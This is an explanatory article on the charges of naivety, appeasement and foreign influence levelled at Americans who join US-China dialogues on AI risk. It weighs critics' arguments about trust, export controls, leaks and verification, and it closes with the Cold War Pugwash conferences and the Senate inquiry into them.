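# Accusations of naivety against Americans who engage China on AI risk

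## The talks and the charges made against those who join them

The United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence, and since 2019 people from the two countries have met to discuss its dangers. They discuss AI in weapons and nuclear command, the help it could give to hackers or to terrorists seeking a biological weapon, and the possibility that people lose control of the systems they build. The Americans at these meetings have included White House staff, a Treasury secretary, retired defence officials, computer scientists and a senator. Critics have called Americans who take part in such contacts naive, appeasers, "useful idiots" or instruments of Chinese influence.

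The talks take place while Washington uses export controls to limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and while American politicians speak of an AI race that their country must win. Hawks, who favour pressure on Beijing, tend to see talks as a distraction from that race or a trap within it, while doves, who favour conciliation, tend to see them as overdue. Even officials who run the talks guard against the charge of naivety. A week before a summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a New York audience that both countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences on AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

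### Who meets whom

Diplomats classify such meetings by who takes part. Joseph Montville, then at the State Department, coined the terms "track one" and "track two" in 1981, and others later added a track between them.

Track I means official talks between governments. At the first such meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* names Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department as the heads of the team. In 2026 Bessent has been the most visible American in the official talks, so the subject is now closely tied to trade.

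In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials join outside experts but attend in a private capacity. Jennifer Staats of the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), which Congress founded, says the format appeals because officials can go beyond their talking points and float ideas without fear that their remarks will become public. The American side usually includes both current and former officials. USIP (2013) sent a former national security adviser and a former chief of naval operations to Beijing with Pentagon and State Department staff for talks on avoiding crises in East Asia. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) cites a dialogue on nuclear weapons that ran from 2004 to 2019 and included active officials and officers. AI was on the agenda of Track 1.5 talks in Beijing in August 2026, when Chinese agencies met a group that included the Asia Society, a New York non-profit, according to MLex's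 *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

Track II talks include no serving officials. The longest-running one on AI pairs the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, with the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, count 14 rounds since October 2019. The Americans are mostly national security people. Colin Kahl, the delegation head, had been under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration (Brookings, 2025). Scientists have their own series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Stuart Russell of Berkeley started with the Canadian Yoshua Bengio and two Chinese colleagues, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin (Tsinghua University, *Tsinghua experts and global AI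 leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026). Business people also take part in some talks. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025) brought together former officials, academics, think tanks and industry for an off-the-record dialogue on the digital economy that included AI.

R. David Edelman of MIT, a former official, has taken part in the Brookings dialogue for seven years. In Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he says that people outside government can use the talks to explore ideas on which policies might overlap, while governments keep "total deniability" about whatever comes out. Officials, who have no time for a hundred hours of dialogue or fifty-page studies, can pick up what is useful and drop the rest. USIP's experts add that unofficial talks work best when they have some connection to formal policy. Participants therefore need to be close enough to government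 to matter but far enough away for government to disown them. This suits officials, but it leaves participants to defend themselves when someone attacks the meeting.

Critics could also quote Montville's own description of track two. He and his co-author William Davidson called it "strategically optimistic, based on best case analysis". But in the same passage they warned that goodwill could not replace official diplomacy and the threat of force behind it.

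### The main contacts, 2019 to 2026

Official contact on AI has been rare, but unofficial contact has been fairly steady. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes a two-year freeze in direct government engagement on AI safety after the Geneva talks. Expert meetings continued during the freeze.

- 23 October 2019 (Track II): the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue opens in Beijing, according to CISS.
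- October 2023 (Track II): scientists hold the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, near Oxford. Tsinghua University lists later sessions in Beijing and Venice (2024), Shanghai (2025) and London (2026).
- November 2023 (Track I): Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agree to hold government talks on AI.
- 14 May 2024 (Track I): the two governments meet in Geneva. Unofficial experts meet in Thailand at about the same time, as DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reported.
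- November 2024 (Track I): Biden and Xi agree that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, a step that Xiao and colleagues treat as a foundation for later talks.
- October 2025 (Track I): Donald Trump and Xi meet in Busan, and both sides speak of continued cooperation on AI, again according to Xiao and colleagues.
- April 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders hosts a public panel with two Chinese scholars, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi.
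- May 2026 (Track I): Trump visits Beijing and the two governments agree to a formal AI dialogue, which South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported.
- 25 August 2026 (Track 1.5): the Beijing meeting with the Asia Society takes place, per MLex.
- September 2026 (Track I): Trump and Xi, meeting in the United States, agree on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report.
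- November 2026 (Track I): Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. This is Bessent's account, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*; VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included it.

The Sanders panel fits none of the tracks. As a senator, Sanders holds public office but does not speak for the government in foreign affairs. He also held the event in public, which Track II organisers mostly avoid.

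### Four kinds of charge

Critics often run their accusations together. Pulled apart, they make four different claims, and each needs its own evidence. (Plenty of criticism makes none of them. Ryan Hass, who co-hosts the Brookings podcast and takes part in its dialogue, faults the Geneva meeting for poor preparation, and he wants more talks.)

The charge of naivety is that the participant is mistaken about Beijing. To support it, the critic has to name the mistaken belief, show that the participant holds it and show that it is false. One such belief might be that Chinese experts fear the same things as American ones. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a first-hand account by someone who has sat in on Track II exchanges, describes the two sides as far apart. Chinese policymakers and industry people mostly cared about American chip restrictions, content rules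 and copyright, while the Americans cared about catastrophic risk and loss of control. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, writes that many experts on both sides share similar concerns. An American who accepted her account without probing it might be naive, though the two accounts are compatible if the experts Xiao has in mind are a worried minority.

The mistake must also affect the decision to take part. Edelman says his dialogue rests on mutual interest because the two governments do not trust each other. Anyone who joins on those terms relies little on Beijing's good faith, so a critic would have to identify a different mistake, perhaps about what Beijing's interests are.

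Calling a participant a **useful idiot** means claiming that they unknowingly serve an aim of the Chinese government. To support this charge, a critic must identify the aim, show that the participant's presence advanced it, and show that the participant did not realise this. The critic must also show some net harm to the United States, because two rivals can both gain from avoiding an accident. Ignorance is the hardest part to prove. *International AI Safety Dialogues*, a guide for organisers published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists harmful outcomes that such meetings might have and ways to avoid them. Organisers who work through a list like that may still misjudge the risk, but they have considered it. The accusation is also awkward to answer, because participants who had been duped would deny it too.

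People commonly credit the phrase "useful idiot" to Lenin, probably wrongly. When the columnist William Safire looked into it in 1987, a librarian at the Library of Congress could not find it in Lenin's works, so Safire called it "a phrase attributed to Lenin". A British periodical had printed it by 1864, before Lenin's birth. The Cold War use appeared in *The New York Times* in June 1948, in a report on Italian socialists who had allied with the communists. By 1959 Americans were using it against other Americans. Congressman Ed Derwinski put into the Congressional Record an editorial that applied the term to citizens who travelled to the Soviet Union to promote peace. Safire observed that people had come to use it for "anybody insufficiently anti-Communist in the view of the phrase's user". After Ronald Reagan negotiated a missile treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, the conservative activist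 Howard Phillips called him a useful idiot for Soviet propaganda.

**Appeasement.** An appeaser makes concessions to an aggressor in the hope of peace. The word recalls the Munich agreement of September 1938, in which Britain and France agreed that Nazi Germany could take the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, came home promising "peace for our time", but German troops occupied Prague in March 1939. "Appeasement" had been a respectable word for settling grievances, and Chamberlain's government used it for its own policy. After the occupation it became an insult, and "Munich" became shorthand for the lesson that concessions encourage aggressors.

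The comparison to Chamberlain requires a concession, since he signed away territory. A meeting on AI risk does not by itself concede anything, although a critic can argue that it confers status or gives Beijing time. The obvious concession would be on export controls, which Washington would relax in exchange for Beijing's commitments on AI safety. Private experts can recommend such a trade but cannot make it, so the charge, strictly speaking, applies only to officials. It also requires that Beijing gave too little in return and that it behaves like the Germany of 1938, which is a large historical claim that critics seldom argue for in full.

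The gravest accusation is that the participant acts for Beijing. To support it, a critic has to show that Beijing pays, instructs or controls the participant. Agreeing with a Chinese position or sharing a platform is not enough. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 draws a similar line, requiring people who do political work in the United States at the order, request or direction of a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department. Payments, at least, leave records that a critic can check. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* lists two private philanthropies, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, as the funders of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, though this is the organiser's own account and covers only one dialogue.

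Evidence for one charge can count against another. A useful idiot does not know whom he serves, while an agent does, so evidence that a delegate took instructions from Beijing disproves the charge that he served it unknowingly. An appeaser may understand the adversary well and yield because resisting looks worse. Showing only that a delegate was wrong about Beijing is not evidence about his loyalty.

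### What was said, what it cost and who changed course

The later sections cover three things about each case: the words critics used about the person and which of the four charges they amount to; what penalty, if any, followed; and whether the person accused, or others who saw what happened, changed their behaviour. A penalty means a loss of office, funding, security clearance (the government's permission to see secret material), invitations or professional standing. A hostile post on social media counts only as criticism unless one of these losses followed.

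The third question concerns what lawyers call a chilling effect, in which people avoid a lawful activity because they fear the consequences. It is by far the hardest to answer, because people who stay away leave no record. The twelfth round of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, in Munich in February 2025, drew nearly 40 members of the two teams, according to CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025), and by June 2026 the series had reached its fourteenth round. Enough Americans were still willing to come. But attendance lists don't include people who turned the invitation down, or those the organisers never asked because they expected a refusal. Even when people give a reason for declining, those who are afraid can say they are busy, which makes them hard to distinguish from people who really are.

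The reasons for gaps in official contact are hard to establish, even when the gaps themselves are visible. Geopolitechs attributes the lack of contact after Trump's return to office to an administration that had little enthusiasm for safety talks and was busy with chip controls. Fear of looking soft on China may also have contributed, but one can't infer that from the length of the gap.

Some people keep taking part but hold the meeting in private, add a hawk to the delegation, or open a speech with a warning about Beijing. These signs are ambiguous too. Brookings says that its teams have met quietly since the beginning, and USIP recommends privacy because it makes for franker talk, so discretion alone doesn't prove fear. Better evidence would be a named person who explains why he or she withdrew, an employer's written rule against such contacts, or a fall in attendance straight after a public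 attack that didn't also occur in similar dialogues nobody attacked. Testimony is also biased, because the people most willing to describe the pressure in public are often those with the least to lose from it.

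## The arguments that such talks are naive, and the replies

Critics who call talks with China on AI risk naive say the Americans involved hold one or more of six mistaken beliefs: that Beijing keeps its word, that it comes to discuss safety rather than chips, that technical exchange reveals nothing of value, that China would slow down if America did, that Chinese experts give their own views, and that someone could check whether both sides kept a deal.

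The disagreement does not follow party lines. When Semafor collected senators' views on the planned government talks in May 2026, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, was "very wary", while James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the Trump administration's approach. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted details.

Critics often combine two claims, that cooperation will come to nothing and that pursuing it will leave the United States worse off. A Washington Post editorial on Senator Sanders made both in its headline, "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous", which Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* reproduces. The two claims need different evidence, and much of what critics cite supports only the first. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works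 on AI safety, gives typical examples. Beijing suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. During the spy balloon incident of 2023, the American defense secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. Both episodes are good reasons to expect little, but neither shows that having the talks or the line made anything worse. A failed attempt at cooperation does harm when Washington makes concessions before getting a result, or drops some other precaution because it expects one.

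Kimmel also polled 13 experts. Seven were former officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China, and six came from Track II work or AI safety. They rated twelve topics for official talks from 1 to 5, for feasibility and for value. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly everything. The results are weak evidence because the sample is tiny and Kimmel recruited most of it from his own contacts.

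Brookings answers the charge that such talks are futile by pointing to the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Brookings says the statement grew out of halting dialogue that people outside government kept going when there was no formal engagement. Brookings ran one of those dialogues, so it is partly judging its own work.

### Beijing breaks or reinterprets what it signs

Blumenthal told Semafor he was not sure that China was "a trustworthy partner". The best test of that doubt is a pledge on hacking that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made in September 2015. Each promised that his government would not "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of trade secrets and other intellectual property. The pledge covered only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

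That clause did not cover ordinary espionage, which suited Washington because American agencies also break into foreign networks. It also meant that the same theft could be allowed or forbidden depending on its purpose. Stealing a jet engine design, for example, would break the pledge if the hackers took it for a maker of airliners, but not if they took it for the air force. An investigator can see what the hackers took but usually not why, and one state-owned company may build both kinds of aircraft. The word "knowingly" provided a second way out, because a government can always call the hackers freelancers. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, which he attributes to neither side trusting the other to judge intent.

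The American security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that successful break-ins by groups it believed to be based in China had dropped sharply. But it dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. It also pointed to other causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the military, public exposure of the hackers and American government action. (The Justice Department had indicted five Chinese army officers in May 2014.) FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so part of the drop may have come from hackers getting better at hiding them.

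The lull did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said publicly that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later the Justice Department charged two men with hacking companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security, and the deputy attorney general said the hacking violated China's 2015 commitment. Beijing denied the accusation.

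In exchange for the pledge, Washington held back sanctions it had been preparing against Chinese companies. It got a public standard that it could accuse Beijing of breaking, and the pledge may have contributed to a lull that was already under way. Whether this was a bad deal for Washington depends on how much of the lull was due to the pledge, and the data are inconclusive.

An agreement on AI could easily have the same weakness in its wording. In September 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV published a post, which many observers read as setting out Beijing's conditions for talks, asking for a distinction between a "genuine security threat" and mere technological competition. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, recommends that the two governments start by agreeing on a definition. Unless they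 define the threat by something a tester can observe, such as whether a model can carry out a particular kind of cyberattack, they will be arguing about intent again. Kimmel warns that even shared words such as "secure and controllable" can mean protecting users to one side and protecting domestic industry to the other.

Like Edelman of the Brookings dialogue, the think tank bases the case for talks on self-interest, not trust. The Communist Party wants to stay in power, a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos would threaten it, and the party probably thinks an American laboratory is the most likely source of one. This inference about the party's motives has no inside evidence behind it, but it doesn't require anyone to think well of Beijing. The argument from broken promises therefore succeeds against pledges that depend on intent, or that Washington makes concessions for in advance. It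 has much less force against an exchange of information, because neither side has promised much that it could break.

### Beijing wants relief from export controls

Supporters of talks mostly accept this description of Beijing's aims. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, writes that the Chinese delegation in Geneva in 2024 was "motivated to lift export controls". In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Singer nevertheless urged the two presidents to put AI on their agenda. Critics worry that Americans who badly want a safety agreement will loosen chip export controls to get one.

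**Chips for safety** means easing export controls in return for Chinese commitments on safety. Washington could not take back delivered chips, which can train models for years, but Beijing could abandon a commitment in a week, perhaps without anyone noticing. If Washington makes concessions for safety measures that China has its own reasons to adopt, Beijing also has a motive to withhold those measures until it gets something in return.

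Singer says Washington should reject such a deal in 2026 as it did in 2024, and he thinks a grand bargain to end the wider AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable. Other supporters of talks agree. In The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke rules out any package deal and writes that "existential risks can't become bargaining chips". Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic negotiators, who already discuss them. Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, who had been to Shanghai and Beijing for unofficial talks, writes in *Ahead of Beijing* that common cause on shared risks "is not a concession". He is right as long as neither side gives anything up in exchange for it.

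A text from Tsinghua CISS, the Brookings dialogue's partner in Beijing, also recommends that the two countries "decouple the governance of risks from the competition over capabilities". An American hawk might be wary of this, because Washington defends its chip controls partly as a way of keeping dangerous capabilities out of Chinese hands, and a clean separation would remove that justification.

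Keeping AI talks separate from trade will be hard in practice, and some of the pressure to join them comes from Americans. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, proposes threatening to throttle trade until Beijing accepts a mutual deal to pace AI development. If Washington makes that threat, Beijing will presumably ask for trade concessions in return. Having Bessent lead the talks also ties them to trade. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market R Street Institute, objects that the Treasury should not be setting technical norms for AI safety and that finance ministries may negotiate binding commitments because these look like results to announce at a summit.

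Beijing has the opposite suspicion. The Korea Times reported that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with CCTV, had warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

The critics are right about what Beijing wants, but the talks would do harm only if the American delegates agreed to it. Delegates who know what the other side will ask for can refuse, as the Americans did in 2024.

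### Technical exchange leaks capability

Blumenthal's most specific fear was that talks would probably involve intellectual property theft, though he gave no example in the remarks that Semafor published. The argument is stronger if it doesn't depend on theft, because even scientists who discuss safety in good faith may hand over useful knowledge. Methods that make a model safer can also make it better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, does both. Sharing test methods carries a similar risk. To find out the most a model can do, testers use tricks that improve its performance, such as telling it to "think step by step", and anyone who learns those tricks can get the same improvement.

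Both examples come from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which compares the risks of different kinds of joint work. It covers four risks: cooperation might push forward the most advanced AI everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opening to do damage, for instance by planting a backdoor (a hidden way into a system). The paper grades four areas of work against each risk, and the table lists the areas from lowest risk to highest.

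| Area of joint work | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
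| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are rated safest because they record what both sides already know, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Verification methods check claims that have already been made, such as how much computing power a training run used, but an inspector in a data centre might still learn about its security systems. Evaluations are rated less safe because testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon takes specialist knowledge that is itself dangerous. Shared infrastructure, such as a computer cluster for safety research, can be used for other purposes.

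The researchers based these grades on their own judgement, supported by examples rather than a count of leaks. Some of them also have a stake in the answer. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Bengio, who co-founded that series, and Singer are co-authors. But nothing in the paper suggests that the researchers played down the risks. They gave warnings about two of the four areas and did not try to measure the benefits of cooperating.

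The subjects that advocates most want to discuss are not the safest ones. Singer would start with testing models for extreme risks, and Kimmel's experts put chemical, biological and nuclear threats near the top, but these are among the more sensitive subjects. Singer would therefore limit what each side shares. The two countries could compare how they organise "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave, without revealing the prompts that extract sensitive data or the specialist biology that developers feed into a model.

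The Center for American Progress goes further and wants both countries to publish their latest research on control and alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend). It sees benefits even if only the Americans publish, because Chinese models might become safer. A loose precedent dates from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall and colleagues note that these early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. The think tank also claims that better alignment techniques give no lasting competitive advantage. That is too confident, because training on human feedback is an alignment technique and it made models more useful.

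*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the two countries have enough common ground to fill an agenda without touching on secrets. In April 2024 the researchers collected 44 government and company documents written for domestic audiences, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They marked 430 passages about an AI risk or a way of governing AI and sorted them with a scheme adapted from one at Georgetown University. Two researchers then separately judged whether the countries' positions on each topic overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly, and talked through their disagreements.

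The team found strong overlap on mundane matters. Both countries worry about unreliable systems and about users who are not told enough, both want to use AI to improve safety, and both bring companies and academics into policymaking. Overlap on dangerous capabilities was moderate. A Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 draft and removed the mention from a later one. The team found some concern about models escaping human control in Chinese documents, but far more in American ones.

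On this basis, they recommended that the two governments discuss tests for capabilities that bear on national security and ways to keep advanced models from groups such as terrorists. Technical bodies could work on product standards, and industry on labelling AI-generated content. They left newer ideas, such as registering models above a certain size, to Track II dialogues. The first recommendation rests on only moderate overlap, so the team must have weighed importance as well as agreement. They acknowledge that common ground does not show where dialogue would be most valuable. Their American sample is also out of date, since it relied heavily on Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has rescinded.

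The fear of leaks is a sound reason to remove particular items from an agenda. It would justify cancelling the meeting only if nothing worth discussing remained, and Siddiqui and colleagues found a fair amount that would remain.

### Talks slow America and not China

The Center for American Progress quotes Bessent as saying on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can't and won't stop AI development, and that's good* says that any American slowdown "would not be reciprocated".

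The critics are probably right to doubt that China would slow down. When the head of the AI company Anthropic proposed in September 2026 that the industry pace its progress, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused American AI executives of spreading threat narratives and provoking confrontation, according to The Insider, a Russian outlet citing The Washington Post. Kimmel compares the situation to nuclear weapons, where Beijing appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating from behind. But the two countries can meet without agreeing to slow down. In *China wartet nicht im KI-Rennen*, Gregor Scheu, a German journalist in Beijing, accepts that Trump is right on the decisive point, that America cannot slow down and trust China to do the same, and concludes that this is why the two should talk.

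A critic therefore has to explain how talking leads to slowing down. The R Street Institute warns that dialogue could drift into a binding treaty. Its example is the 1922 agreement by the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy to limit their battleships. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934 and then built freely, while the others had spent a decade planning their fleets around the limits. This is the best historical argument against a treaty, but R Street still supports dialogue and recommends continuing it without signing anything.

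*A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, an article in the hostile newsletter The Dossier, uses the example of the Paris climate agreement, under which America promised prompt cuts while China's emissions could grow until about 2030. But each country wrote its own pledge, and anyone could read the difference at the time. The Dossier's complaint is about what Obama's negotiators accepted, and it falls short of showing that Beijing tricked them.

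Talks could also delay American action. Kimmel reports that hawks think drawn-out negotiations hold up changes to the status quo, which in some areas is what Beijing wants. To support this argument, a critic would have to find an American measure that officials postponed for the sake of the talks. One candidate is the action against Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) that the Trump administration reportedly considered in 2026 before backing away. But the Center for American Progress attributes the retreat to resistance from American technology companies. It adds that Washington has restricted American models more than Chinese ones, at one point taking two of Anthropic's off the market for weeks. Washington imposed those restrictions without any agreement with Beijing.

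The argument is strongest against advocates who do want a slowdown. The Center for American Progress wants the American side to ask China directly whether it is open to pacing AI development. Kimmel, who also supports talks, criticizes the more ambitious versions of this idea. He calls one, which imagines a pause in AI training by 2029, "wide-eyed", which comes close to accusing other supporters of naivety. The objection would not apply to pacing that binds both countries, if each could see that the other was complying.

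### Chinese experts cannot speak independently of the state

Before Sanders's panel, The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, alleged that the senator was working with people "closely linked to the Chinese Communist Party" (Stoll, in *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*). The article described Tsinghua University, where the panellist Xue Lan is a dean, as funded by the party. Working at a public university doesn't show that a scholar takes instructions from the party. A stronger argument is that an expert who lives under a one-party state and wants to keep his position cannot freely tell a foreign audience that his government is wrong, so when he agrees with Beijing, an American listener can't tell whether he means it or is being careful.

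Chinese public statements in 2026 could come from people who share a worry about AI risk or from people following the same instructions. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in Munich in February. In Davos, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state body, called for the official dialogue to resume. China's ambassador in Washington spoke of a "race to the top" on safety.

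At the panel, Xue disputed that the United States and China are in an AI race, a position convenient for Beijing. But he and the other Chinese guest, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, had backed a statement against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. That limit would apply to Chinese companies as well as American ones. Zeng said that scientists must keep "a very independent role", and he may be doing so, but his statement doesn't prove it.

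Track II talks don't need the Chinese participants to be independent, since a scholar with no standing in Beijing couldn't carry messages there. But a well-connected scholar's agreement shouldn't be counted as independent confirmation, and there is other evidence to consider. Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing, found that monthly output of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced AI rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. The Korea Times reports that the group also found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has run its own tests for extreme risks, and Singer notes that an Anthropic co-founder called the results similar to his company's.

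The critics have a point about testimony. It applies most strongly to public events, where the audience hears the speech and has no chance to press the speaker in private, but it is a weak reason to stay away from a closed meeting.

### No agreement could be verified

Naval inspectors could measure a battleship's tonnage, but the R Street Institute points out that AI has no equivalent, since a count of a model's parameters (the numbers it adjusts in training) is a poor guide to what it can do. The institute adds that a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it. Its example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history, which the countries that complied did not detect.

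Researchers who work on verification would measure the use of chips rather than the number of parameters. Training the most advanced models takes specialised chips in large data centres, so a treaty might require each side to declare its data centres and prove how it uses the chips. Bucknall and colleagues describe several such proposals, but they call methods for verifying chip use "nascent" and say these would have to withstand physical tampering. They also say that mathematical proofs that a system behaves as specified are far from ready for language models. The critics are therefore right that a treaty limiting AI training would be hard to police in 2026.

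In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes a pact built on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which she says would not require trust. But the governments would still need to detect violations to enforce the brakes.

Much of what the two governments could agree on needs no inspectors. R Street itself praises the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. If Beijing didn't answer a similar line, Washington would know at once, and would lose little as long as it hadn't relied on the line alone. The two governments could also exchange reports of AI incidents without inspections. Each side might hold some back, but even an incomplete report can help the other avoid the same accident. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons has no inspection clause, but each country has its own reasons to keep a machine from starting a nuclear war.

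The lack of verification is also a reason to hold talks on developing it jointly. A method that one country designs alone will look suspicious to the other, so Bucknall and colleagues want rivals to develop such methods together, as American and Soviet scientists did for nuclear tests. They acknowledge that a partner could hide a flaw in the system and later use it to fake compliance, so they propose developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find the flaws. That should work better for software than for chips. Because American companies design most advanced chips, Beijing would have more reason than Washington to suspect a hidden flaw in the hardware.

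## A Cold War precedent: American scientists at the Pugwash conferences

Some of today's unofficial dialogues on AI cite the Pugwash conferences as their model. Western and Soviet scientists began meeting at these conferences in 1957 to discuss how to control nuclear weapons. American politicians accused the Americans who attended of helping Moscow. Historians have since read the Soviet delegates' instructions and reports and can check the accusations against them, but comparable records aren't available for the talks with China.

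The conferences grew out of a manifesto against nuclear war that the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued with other scientists in 1955. *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) collects archival studies of the conferences. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries attended the first, in July 1957, in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. After that, a committee organised one or two conferences a year and chose the guests, often on personal recommendation. The 1963 conference in Dubrovnik had 64 participants from 24 countries, including 13 Americans and 11 Soviets, according to the Pugwash newsletter (1963).

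Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman who made his fortune in railways, steel and coal, paid for the first Pugwash meeting and hosted it on his estate. He was an awkward patron because he campaigned for friendship with the Soviet Union and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. The American group later relied on foundation grants and small gifts from participants. In 1964 the Soviet Academy of Sciences gave the London office $3,000 in Western currency and a credit of 5,000 roubles, most of which the office could not use.

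### The Pauling summons and the Senate staff analysis

The attack came from the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, which investigated communist subversion. Its first target was Linus Pauling, a chemist and Nobel laureate who had been to Pugwash conferences but had organised a petition against nuclear testing independently of them. *Time* magazine reported that 11,021 scientists from 49 countries eventually signed it, more than 200 of them Soviet. *Time* also pointed out that the petition called for an end to all tests but did not mention inspection, the main point in dispute between Washington and Moscow.

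The subcommittee subpoenaed Pauling on 17 June 1960. He said it wanted to ask about communist participation in "a propaganda campaign against nuclear testing" (*Inquiry Subpoenas Pauling*, The Press, 1960). He had sworn that he was not a communist. On 21 June he refused to name the people who had helped him collect signatures. He expected the senators to use the names for reprisals, and the newspaper report *Anti-Test Campaign* quoted him as saying that his conscience would not let him protect himself by "sacrificing the idealistic young people".

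*The Case of Dr. Pauling*, a defence of the inquiry, argues that a communist never acts simply as an individual, because he belongs to a disciplined organisation under a hostile government. If communists had gathered the signatures, the public had an interest in knowing it, and the subcommittee said it already had evidence that they had infiltrated the test-ban movement. That was a reason to look into the organisers, but it had no bearing on whether fallout was dangerous or a ban was wise. In March 1961 the subcommittee accused Pauling of "consistent pro-Soviet bias" and said communists had exploited his petition, according to The Press' *Pro-Soviet Bias* (1961). This finding was weaker than the theory behind the inquiry, since communists could have exploited the petition without Pauling taking orders from anyone.

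Two months later the subcommittee turned to the conferences. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Pugwash conferences, staff analysis* (1961) ran to 139 pages, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reprinted its fifteen conclusions in a newsletter. The staff concluded that a leading French communist had helped to start the conferences and that Eaton's money had made them possible. They also concluded that the Soviet Academy, which was under party discipline, had chosen the Soviet delegates, and that these delegates had far more political and military experience than the Americans, who came merely as individuals. In the staff's view, the meetings served a Soviet design to discredit American nuclear policy and weakened American scientists' will to resist. The last conclusion was that the Americans generally had "no clear understanding" of how international communism worked in science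 or how the Academy was tied to the party.

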